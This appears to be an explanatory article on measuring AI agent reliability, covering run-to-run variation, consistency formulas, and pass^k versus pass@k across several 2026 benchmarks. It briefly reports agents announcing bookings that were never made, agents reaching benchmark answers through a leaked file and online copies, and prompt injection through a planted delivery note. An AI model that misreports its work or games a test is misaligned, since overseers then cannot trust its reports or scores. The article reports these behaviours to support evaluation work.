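# Result consistency and adversarial test pass rates as measures of AI agent reliability

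## Agents, runs and why results vary

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and look things up on the web, and anyone who gives work to an agent wants to know how reliable it is. Testers commonly measure this in two ways. They repeat a task, or change it slightly, and check whether the results agree, which measures result consistency. Or they try to make the agent misbehave and count how often it behaves properly anyway, which gives an adversarial pass rate. Both measures are percentages, and interpreting them requires knowing what an agent consists of, what counts as a pass, and why the same agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

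### Agent, task, run, grader

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, handles everything else the agent does. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines an agent as a pair (m, h) of a model and a harness. It defines a harness as three procedures: one chooses what the model sees, one carries out the model's actions and updates the record, and one ends the session.

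An agent works in a loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, represents one round as S → Y → A → O → S′. The state S consists of the goal, the conversation so far, the available tools, and the condition of outside databases and web pages. The model generates text Y from this state. The harness extracts an action A, such as a database query, from that text and carries it out. The outside system returns an observation O. The harness adds O to the state to produce S′, and the next round starts from there.

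In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. The shop's written policy gives a full refund to customers who ask within 30 days of delivery, but no refund on clearance items. A customer writes that she wants to return a kettle. In the first round, the model requests her order, and the harness returns a record showing that the kettle was delivered twelve days ago and sold at full price. In the second, the model compares this record with the policy and requests a refund, which the harness enters in the order database. In the third, the agent tells her that the money is on its way.

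As a test, this is one task, made up of a starting state, a request and a rule for what counts as success. A run is one attempt at the task from a fresh copy of the starting state, and the trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's actions in that run. The grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, marks the run as pass or fail. For refunds, the grader can be a short program that compares the order database at the end of the run with the state the policy requires. The run passes only if the two match, which means the agent refunded the right amount where the policy grants a refund, gave no refund where it does not, and changed nothing else.

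Tests check the database rather than the conversation because an agent can claim to have done something it hasn't. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that announces a flight booking when no reservation exists. Checking only the end state can also miss errors. The refund agent would pass if it paid out the right amount without confirming who was asking, so a sample refund task in the guide also requires a call to an identity check. The expected answer can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that let it serve the customer better than the official solution did.

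An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Newer models show gaps of similar size. In *ShellBench* (2026), which ran eleven models in the same five harnesses, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in the Claude Code harness, 8.2 points below its own average. Some of these differences may come from chance or from a poor connection between harness and benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons did not check whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same one, and cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Some harness effects remained in its own reruns, including one of 14 points,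 but only for particular pairings of model and harness, and the direction of the effect changed with the model.

### Why the same agent gives different results

One cause is deliberate. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each candidate token i it computes a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

and draws the next token at random with those probabilities. The temperature T sets how much room chance gets. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a support agent with four possible next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, passes the case to a person with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and refuses outright with probability 0.019. (A real model would spell out each move over several tokens.) So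 about two customers in a hundred would get a refusal before the agent had looked at anything. At T = 0.5 that falls to about one in a thousand.

Runs still differ when testers set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. Other users' traffic therefore slightly changes the scores for a given request. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one the software picks, and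 the model then generates the rest of its text from a different token.

The company sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

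Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens by running small models on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. In one model the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), each time when the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. These rare changes add up over a whole answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training to widen the gap between the leading scores lowered this to 38.1% but reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The batch effect also varied with text length. One model showed none at 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, in batches of 8 or 16, more than half its steps came out slightly different, so testing only at 512 tokens would have missed the problem.

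For agents, differences between runs affect the final result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. They tested three models in two harnesses, at the usual temperatures and at zero, and ran every task ten times in each set-up. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical passes through the tasks. At temperature zero, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two of its runs at that temperature produced the same text for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first looked in a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Setting the temperature to zero can also lower the success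 rate, as with one model that solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Results for customer-service agents also depend on the simulated customer, which is usually a second language model. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested one agent (GPT-5.5) on 375 tasks with seven different models playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 overall, and from 0.588 to 0.886 on the 114 retail tasks. They ran each task only once per customer, so part of the spread is chance, but on the retail tasks chance accounts for a standard error of only about four points, and the spread was 30. The most common fault was that the simulated customer volunteered details before the agent asked for them. In the kettle case, a customer who opens with her order number and delivery date spares the agent a step it might have got wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real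 Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative, giving more information up front and pushing back less when things went wrong.

Results can also vary because of systems outside the tester's control. A fresh copy of the order database restores the shop's own records, but if the agent also reads a courier's tracking page, that page may have changed since yesterday or may time out. Fixing the random draws doesn't prevent this. Hydari and Iqbal advise testers to record what the tools returned and replay it. The tests in *What Does a Harness Buy?* went further and blocked the agents' network access to everything except the model.

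An agent may also change while keeping the same name. In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and a new instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one later test by 3%. Fortune (2026) described the lower default as a quiet change, while the company pointed to its changelog and a notice inside the product. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and early reports were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Faults in the software that serves the models can also affect results. The developer Simon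 Willison noted that a botched upgrade of this software degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of runs that pass, averaged over the tasks in a test. Reliability has an older and stricter meaning in engineering, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) restate in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. It is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time in stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold AI systems to that standard in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence, which may no longer hold once someone changes the prompt, the model or a tool. They argue that average accuracy measures only what a system is capable of. Rabanser and colleagues accept the definition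 but doubt that anyone can apply it to agents yet. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, which leaves it unclear whether it failed, and nobody can list in advance the web pages and requests it will meet. Their paper offers practical measurements in the meantime.

Two refund agents can be equally accurate but differ in how consistently they handle the same request. Suppose one refund request in ten concerns a clearance item. The steady agent wrongly refunds every clearance item and handles every other request correctly. The erratic agent errs on one run in ten, whatever the item. Both are right 90% of the time.

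If every task is run twice, the steady agent's two results always agree. The erratic agent's results agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they differ on nearly one task in five. On a test of 100 tasks, ten of them about clearance items, the steady agent scores exactly 90 every time. The erratic agent's score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so it may score 87 on one run and 93 on the next with nothing changed.

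Rabanser and colleagues prefer the agent with fixed failures, since its owner can find them and put up a guardrail. The shop could send all clearance requests to a member of staff and have no errors left, and no such rule would catch the erratic agent. That seems right as far as it goes, but random errors have a remedy too. If the shop runs the erratic agent three times on each request and takes the majority verdict, the error rate falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, provided that the errors are independent. Repetition does nothing for the steady agent, which would be wrong three times over. Its 90% also depends on what customers happen to buy. After a big sale, clearance items might make up 30% of requests, and its accuracy would drop to 70% while the erratic agent's stayed where it was. (Engineers call this mix of demands in actual use the operational profile.)

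Real agents fall somewhere between the two, and better accuracy has not consistently made them dependable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but a combined score for consistency, robustness to small changes and self-assessment improved only a little, and hardly at all on one of their two sets of tasks. The combined score depends on weightings that others might choose differently, and they used only one harness for each set of tasks. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, so if anything they understated how much these agents vary.

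Tests of the refund agent should answer two questions. The first is whether its result stays the same when it should. An agent fails this test if it approves three of five identical requests, or if it refunds the kettle when the customer writes "send back" but refuses when she writes "return". A delivery date of 45 days ago, however, should change the result. Testers often score repeated runs by pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task pass. The second question is whether the agent still behaves correctly when someone tries to break it. A customer might claim an approval that no manager gave, or a third party might plant instructions in a delivery note that the agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues measure only natural variation and accidental faults, not attacks. Consistency and resistance to attack don't predict each other. The steady agent, for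 example, gives consistent results, but any customer who has noticed that it wrongly refunds clearance items can get a refund every time.

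## When two outputs count as the same

Whether two runs count as the same depends on what the tester compares, which could be the wording of the answer, its meaning, the pass or fail mark, the final state of the environment, the sequence of actions or the cost. Two runs often agree on one of these and differ on another.

Suppose the kettle cost $40. One run ends with the message "Your $40 refund is on its way" and another with "I've sent $40 back to your card", which mean the same thing in different words. But if the second run never entered the refund, the order database shows a refund only after the first.

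Runs can also get the same mark and leave different states behind. If the correct refund is $40, the grader fails both a run that refunds nothing and one that refunds $80. Two runs that both leave the correct refund in the database can get different marks if the grader also requires an identity check and one run skipped it. Runs that end in the same state may have taken different routes, for instance if one looked up the order before checking the customer's identity and the other did so afterwards. They may also differ in cost, if one reads the order once and the other reads it six times.

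*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured several of these levels separately. It ran six models, the newest from 2025, ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments passed to the tools, such as dates and search phrases. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word, even when the tool sequences were identical, so a tester who compared wording would call almost every agent inconsistent.

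Yagubyan then checked which kind of agreement went with correct results. When agreement on tool sequences was 0.90 or higher, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% otherwise. Agreement on arguments had no significant link with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that testers can use agreement on tool sequences as a stand-in for reliability when they have no answer key. However, the link between tool sequences and correctness comes partly from the marking rules, which failed any run that left out a required tool, and leaving out a tool also changes the sequence. Much of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, but a difference in arguments can also be an error, such as a refund of $400 instead of $40.

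A comparison by meaning would ignore the capital letter and catch the extra zero. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a score of this kind, which starts from identical histories and measures how much the agent's next actions differ in meaning at each turn. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers treat two situations as similar if the behaviour that follows from them is similar.

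### How the Princeton study scores consistency

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University score whether each run passes, its sequence of actions and its cost. They tested 15 agents on 165 research questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, whose answer key another team had checked for errors. A run passes on GAIA if it gives the one correct short answer, and on τ-bench if the final database matches a target, as in the refund test. They report five runs per task, and score reworded instructions and tool failures separately.

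For outcome consistency, let p be the share of a task's runs that passed. The task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run passes or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. A task that passes four runs out of five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

The formula rescales the probability that two runs agree. If an agent passes a task with probability p, two runs get the same mark with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that probability and subtracting one gives (2p − 1)². The erratic refund agent's runs agree 82% of the time, so its true score is 0.64, while the steady agent's is 1.

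Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, explains an error in the formula an earlier preprint used for its outcome scores. The formula divided the variance across runs by the largest variance possible at the task's pass rate, then subtracted the result from one. It used the sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a wider population and, for five pass/fail runs, is 1.25 times too large for this purpose. Every task with mixed results therefore scored −0.25, which the software changed to 0, so a task that passed four times in five scored the same as one that passed twice in five. Outcome scores from the preprint are not comparable with the corrected ones.

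The corrected formula also needs careful reading. An agent that fails every run of every task scores a perfect 1. An agent that passes each run with probability one half ought to score 0, but over five runs its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly. The closest split, three against two, scores 0.04 and happens 20 times in 32. A split of four against one scores 0.36 and happens 10 times in 32, and unanimous results score 1 and happen twice in 32. The average of these is 0.2. In general, with K runs per task, the expected score is

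(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K,

so fewer runs make an agent look more consistent. The researchers say that they want to describe the runs they observed, and for that purpose the formula is fine. Someone who wants to predict the next run should allow for the extra term.

The extra term matters here because some of the published τ-bench figures appear to come from three runs per task. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages list accuracies of 20.5%, 60.3% and 79.5% on the 26 tasks. These match 16, 47 and 62 passes out of 78 runs, and none of them matches a whole number of passes out of 130, the total for five runs per task. The outcome scores of 0.761, 0.795 and 0.829 also fit three runs, with mixed results on seven, six and five tasks. With three runs, an agent that passes half the time on every task has an expected score of 0.33.

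For trajectories there are two scores. One compares the mix of actions. For each run, the researchers work out what share of the actions belongs to each type. They compare the shares P and Q of two runs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where M is the average of P and Q. This is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. The score is one minus the average over all pairs of runs. The other score compares the order of actions by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. They divide it by the length of the longer sequence, average over pairs and subtract from one.

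Suppose one run of the refund agent checks identity, looks up the order and pays, and another looks up the order, checks identity and pays. The mix of actions is identical, so the mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means substituting two of the three actions, so the order score is 1/3.

Princeton's *Methodology* page, which predates the correction to the outcome formula, says that the trajectory scores compare only successful runs. If that is still true, a weak agent's trajectory scores are based on the few tasks it solved more than once.

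Resource consistency is based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The researchers compute it for each resource, such as money, time and number of calls to the model, and take C = exp(−average coefficient of variation). An agent that always uses the same amount scores 1. In their example, an agent uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. That pair of runs would score about 0.40 on those two resources, so an agent can score well above zero even when its resource use is very uneven. Some of the variation in time may come from how busy the provider's servers are rather than from the agent.

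The combined consistency score gives equal weight to outcome, trajectory and resources, so two thirds of it concerns how the agent worked rather than whether it succeeded.

### What the scores show

On the corrected figures, averaged over the two sets of tasks, the 15 agents score 0.55 to 0.87 for outcome, 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions, 0.58 to 0.78 for their order, and 0.68 to 0.81 for resources. The mean outcome score is 0.73. Allowing for the extra term, this means two runs of the same task get different marks about one time in six if each task had five runs, or one time in five if it had three. That consistency is low for an agent that handles refunds without supervision.

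The four scores come from different formulas, so ranking them doesn't mean much. Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency the hardest to achieve, but in the corrected figures the score for the order of actions has a slightly lower mean, 0.70.

All 15 agents score higher on the mix of actions than on their order. The researchers call this a "what but not when" pattern and interpret it as a sign of weak planning. Some of the gap follows from the definitions, since a run that reorders its actions loses points only on order, while a run with a different mix loses points on both. A different order is also not necessarily a worse plan. The refund agent does equally well whether it looks up the purchase or checks the customer's identity first.

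Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent passed 12.9% of its runs and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. The three agents ranked highest for overall reliability also scored 0.84, though they passed between 68.5% and 79.2% of their runs. Based on matching these figures against the τ-bench pages and the overall averages, the least accurate agent is Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, and GPT-5.5 passed 62.8% of its GAIA runs but scored only 0.60 for consistency.

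The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways of solving a task, which adds variation. Another explanation is that the outcome formula leaves little room for inconsistency in an agent that fails nearly every task. Because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, an agent with overall accuracy a can't have an outcome consistency score below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy and 0.07 at 62.8%, however the passes are distributed across tasks.

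Across all 15 agents, outcome consistency is highest for the most and least accurate. The four agents with accuracy above 74% score at least 0.81, and Claude 3 Haiku, with 16.7% accuracy over both sets, scores 0.80. The ten in between score from 0.55 to 0.73. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that some models become more consistent on difficult GAIA questions, probably because they fail every time.

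An agent can also score high on both accuracy and consistency by looking up the answers. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file in the working directory and through copies of the questions online. They blocked both routes before producing the corrected figures.

### When a varying path matters

The path an agent takes matters when someone has to check it. A bank or an airline may need to show an auditor how the agent reached a decision, and each new path is another one to examine. Rabanser and colleagues also mention that a programming agent's changes are harder to review and undo when it edits files in a different order each time, even if the final code is correct.

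Open-ended work can call for varied outputs. An agent that suggests product names, for example, is little use if it suggests the same five every time. Variety may also help an agent get around an unexpected obstacle. The researchers therefore let users of the scores drop trajectory consistency from the total and treat it as a diagnostic. This is reasonable, but two organisations' combined scores are then comparable only if both made the same choice.

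Overall similarity is a blunt measure for audits. Suppose one refund run looks up the order, checks identity and pays, and another looks up the order, pays and then checks identity. The order score for this pair is 1/3, the same as for the harmless swap earlier, even though the second run paid someone before checking their identity. A grader that requires the identity check to come before the payment would catch this and ignore the harmless swap.

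To reduce the work of monitoring, Yagubyan suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run, because 60% of the differences between runs began there. But the tasks were short, averaging about two calls for the easy ones and three for the hard ones, so most differences had to start early. In the refund example, the third call moves the money, and this check would not cover it.

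### Consistent and right, consistent and wrong

Consistency and correctness can combine in four ways, which look like this for the refund agent:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Refunds the $40 kettle on every run | Refunds a clearance item on every run |
| Inconsistent | Refunds the kettle on every run, by a different route each time | Refuses the kettle on one run and refunds $80 on the next |

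The "inconsistent and right" cell only makes sense when outputs are compared by wording, route or cost. An agent that is right on every run gets the same pass mark each time, so its marks can't be inconsistent.

Which tasks fall in the "inconsistent and wrong" cell also depends on the level at which outputs are compared. Refusing the kettle and refunding $80 are different errors, but both runs fail, so the Princeton formula counts them as perfectly consistent. The Princeton tracker describes outcome consistency as whether the agent gives the same final response every time, which is stricter than the formula. The difference matters in practice because models do change their answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that models gave at least one different answer on a large share of difficult science questions when asked again. Some of those changes will be from one wrong answer to another,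 which pass marks don't show.

Agents that are consistently wrong are the hardest to catch by repeated testing, because their results don't vary. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether programming agents can improve qualities of software other than what it does, includes an agent built on GPT-4.1 that scored 0.0 in all five passes through the tasks. That failure was easy to see because the tests had a grader. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes failures by programming agents that are "confident, consistent, and silent", where nothing in the agent's behaviour alerts the user. It draws a parallel with educational and psychological testing, which distinguishes repeatable measurements from valid ones. For example, a set of scales that always reads two kilos too high gives repeatable measurements that are wrong.

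Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, but the two tend to go together. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on programming tasks in which more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found the same pattern across tasks. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, and a model typically took between 2.3 and 4.2 different routes over ten runs of a question. On questions where a model took at most two routes, 82–87% of answers were right, compared with 41–65% where it took four or more. The gap remained after Mehta controlled for question difficulty.

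Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, since detecting it doesn't require an answer key. Mehta had the models answer only when three runs agreed. They answered 54–62% of the questions and got 87–88% of those right, which was 6 to 14 points better than a single run. The shop could use the same rule and send a request to a member of staff whenever three runs disagree. But the rule would miss errors on which all three runs agree, and in Mehta's test 12–13% of the agreed answers were wrong.

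## Success on every repeat of one task

When three runs agree on a wrong refund, their agreement is no help to the customer. Testers who want consistency and correctness in one figure use pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task pass. Its older counterpart is pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k runs passes. If each run of a task passes with probability p, and the runs are independent,

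pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

The erratic refund agent, which has a 90% chance of being right on each run of any item, has a pass@3 of 99.9% and a pass^3 of 72.9%. The two measures are equal for a single run, and the gap between them widens as k grows.

pass@k suits someone who can tell a good result from a bad one and try again. A programmer whose code has automatic tests can let an agent attempt a fix five times and keep whichever version passes. pass^k suits someone who needs every run to work, such as a shop whose customers each get one run and never see the alternatives.

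Mark Chen and colleagues used pass@k in 2021 to score models that write code, a task where a program can check every attempt. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from which the Princeton researchers took their airline tasks.

For a whole benchmark, testers calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, raising the overall success rate to the kth power generally gives a different number. For example, the steady refund agent always fails on clearance items and always succeeds on everything else. If one task in ten concerns a clearance item, its pass^8 is 90%, because it passes the other nine on every run. Raising its overall success rate, also 90%, to the eighth power would give 43%.

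### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p for a real agent and task. The tester has c passes in n runs and can estimate pass^k from them in two ways. The unbiased estimator, which also comes from τ-bench, is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. It is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. The plug-in estimator puts the observed success rate in place of p:

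(c / n)^k.

The unbiased and plug-in estimates can differ widely. Suppose an agent passes 8 runs out of 10 and the tester wants to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

If the agent's true success rate on this task is 80%, the plug-in estimate of 16.8% is exactly right for this test. Over many ten-run tests, however, the unbiased estimator is right on average and the plug-in estimator is too high. All ten runs pass in 10.7% of such tests, nine pass in 26.8%, eight in 30.2%, and fewer in the rest. The unbiased estimates for these results are 100%, 20%, 2.2% and 0%, and their average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 16.8%. The plug-in estimates average 28.7%.

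The plug-in estimate is too high on average because, with the eighth power, a lucky result raises it more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Nine passes in ten give an estimate of 43.0%, which is 26 points too high, while seven in ten give 5.8%, only 11 points too low. Milletarì and Kundu describe the same fault as drawing k runs from the record with replacement, which can count one successful run several times as if each were new evidence. Either estimate may be far off on a single task. Over a benchmark of several hundred tasks, the unbiased estimator's errors tend to cancel, but the plug-in's upward bias remains.

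The bias is small when n is much larger than k. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short online guide, gives only the plug-in formula for pass^k. In its example of 70 passes in 100 runs with k = 3, the plug-in formula gives 34.3% and the unbiased estimator gives 33.9%.

The unbiased estimator gives zero for any task with fewer than k passes, so an agent that passes 19 of 20 runs of a task gets the same pass^20 as one that passes none. When k equals n, the estimate is the share of tasks the agent passed on every run.

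### Three runs per task

*ShellBench* shows that real agents' success rates vary widely from task to task. Its 100 tasks come from groups of similar requests among more than ten million that people had sent to personal AI assistants. In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant that four friends can all reach, afford and eat at. Each task comes with a realistic folder of files, typically about 190, some of which are out of date or contradict each other. Twelve models attempted the tasks in five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three runs of each task at each setting. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, so the total was 53,100 runs, all from November 2026.

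GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, passing 62.5% of single runs. Its results cover 1,500 cases, each of which is one task in one harness at one level of effort. At least one of three runs passed in 75.1% of cases, and all three passed in 48.8%. If every case had the same 62.5% chance of success, the agent would pass at least once in 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7% of cases and all three times in 0.625³ = 24.4%. Retries therefore helped much less than that assumption predicts, and the agent passed all three runs twice as often as predicted.

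The three published figures determine how many cases passed zero, one, two or three times. Out of every 100 cases, 24.9 never passed and 48.8 passed all three runs, which leaves 26.3 with mixed results. The 300 runs of those 100 cases include 187.5 passes, and 146.4 of these come from the cases that always passed. The remaining 41.1 passes come from the 26.3 mixed cases, which each passed once or twice, so 14.8 cases passed twice and 11.5 passed once.

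| Passes in three runs | GPT-6 Astra's cases | If every case had a 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs (74.7 out of 112.5 per 100 cases) come from cases that failed all three times. If every case were equally likely to fail, that share would be about one in seven. Most of the failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, though the harness and the level of effort may also play a part. In this respect GPT-6 Astra resembles the steady refund agent more than the erratic one, and studying the quarter of cases that failed every time would probably reveal much of what goes wrong.

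However, three runs are too few to classify individual tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task passes all three runs about half the time, and one with a 20% chance fails all three just as often. Some of the mixed results may also come from the grader, a language model that both passed and failed six of 40 pieces of work when grading the same work repeatedly.

Models with similar single-run scores can have different pass^3 scores (the share of cases passed on all three runs). In the OpenClaw harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 49.3% of runs and Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7%, but Opus passed all three runs in 32.3% of cases and Muse in 24.3%. A model can also have a higher single-run score but a lower pass^3 score in one harness than in another. Claude Fable 5.2 passed more single runs in Claude Code than in the Pi harness (63.0% against 61.0%), but passed all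 three runs in fewer cases (44.7% against 48.3%). Differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

### Twenty runs per task

Repeating a task more times shows more clearly whether an agent completes it dependably or by luck. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks that they published in August 2026. The agents handle requests much like the kettle refund. They change hotel bookings, update car insurance, process returns, and give staff at a bank or a consulting firm access to software. The grader checks whether the simulated company's final records match the one correct state, and for 30 tasks a language model also checks the final message.

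Claude Opus 5 did best on single runs, with 66.5%, and its pass^20 was 47.5%. Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell much further, from 57.4% to 17.6%. The number of tasks that each model passed every time, sometimes or never explains the difference:

| Model | Single-run success | Passed 20 of 20 | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
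| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score within a point of each other on single runs, but GPT-6 Astra gets 231 tasks right every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. A company that compared only single runs would have no reason to prefer either. For a fixed set of unsupervised jobs, GPT-6 Astra would be a much better choice, provided the company first found out which jobs the model gets right every time.

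Li and colleagues calculate pass^20 with the plug-in estimator, because the unbiased one gives zero for every task with fewer than 20 passes and so hardly separates the weaker models. Most of their published figures are therefore higher than the share of tasks that passed all 20 times. For GPT-5.4 the published figure is 30.6%, but 128 of the 507 tasks, or 25.2%, passed every time. For Kimi-K3 the figures are 17.6% and 13.4%. The 47.5% published for Claude Opus 5 matches 241 out of 507 exactly, so it appears to be the share that passed every time. Comparing it with the other models' plug-in figures understates its lead. By the share of tasks that passed every time, Claude Opus 5 is still first, and GPT-6 Astra is second with 45.6%.

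The order is quite different by pass@20. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, while GPT-6 Astra solved only 71.0%. With enough retries, Kimi-K3 would be the better choice for someone who could tell which run had succeeded, but that is hard on these tasks. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed the company's records and then ended the conversation normally, with nothing left to ask. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error. A customer or supervisor who saw only the closing message would often have had no reason to ask for another try.

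Retrying also assumes that the failed attempt changed nothing. That is true in a test, where every run starts fresh, but in the shop an agent that had refunded $80 for a $40 kettle would first have to recover the money, and a second attempt that ignored the first might pay the customer again. In 43% of the failed runs on Thinkingbox, the records contained an unwanted extra change.

Because pass^k and pass@k measure different things, a model can improve on one and not the other. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on separate tasks in the Thinkingbox environment. Its single-run success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and its pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but its pass@20 hardly moved. The training had mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Across the 104 bank-support tasks, the success rate rose on 69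 and fell on 28, although many of those changes were small enough to be chance.

### Why some tasks pass only sometimes

Repetition matters for tasks that an agent solves on some runs but not others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happens with agents that operate a computer through its screen, using OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on real desktop software. It calls a task consistently solved if every run passes, inconsistently solved if only some do, and never solved if none does. With GPT-5 as the model, at least one of ten runs passed on about 78% of tasks and all ten passed on about 36%, which leaves about 42% inconsistently solved and 22% never solved.

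They tested three explanations for the middle group: chance in the model or the computer, unclear instructions, and changes of plan between runs.

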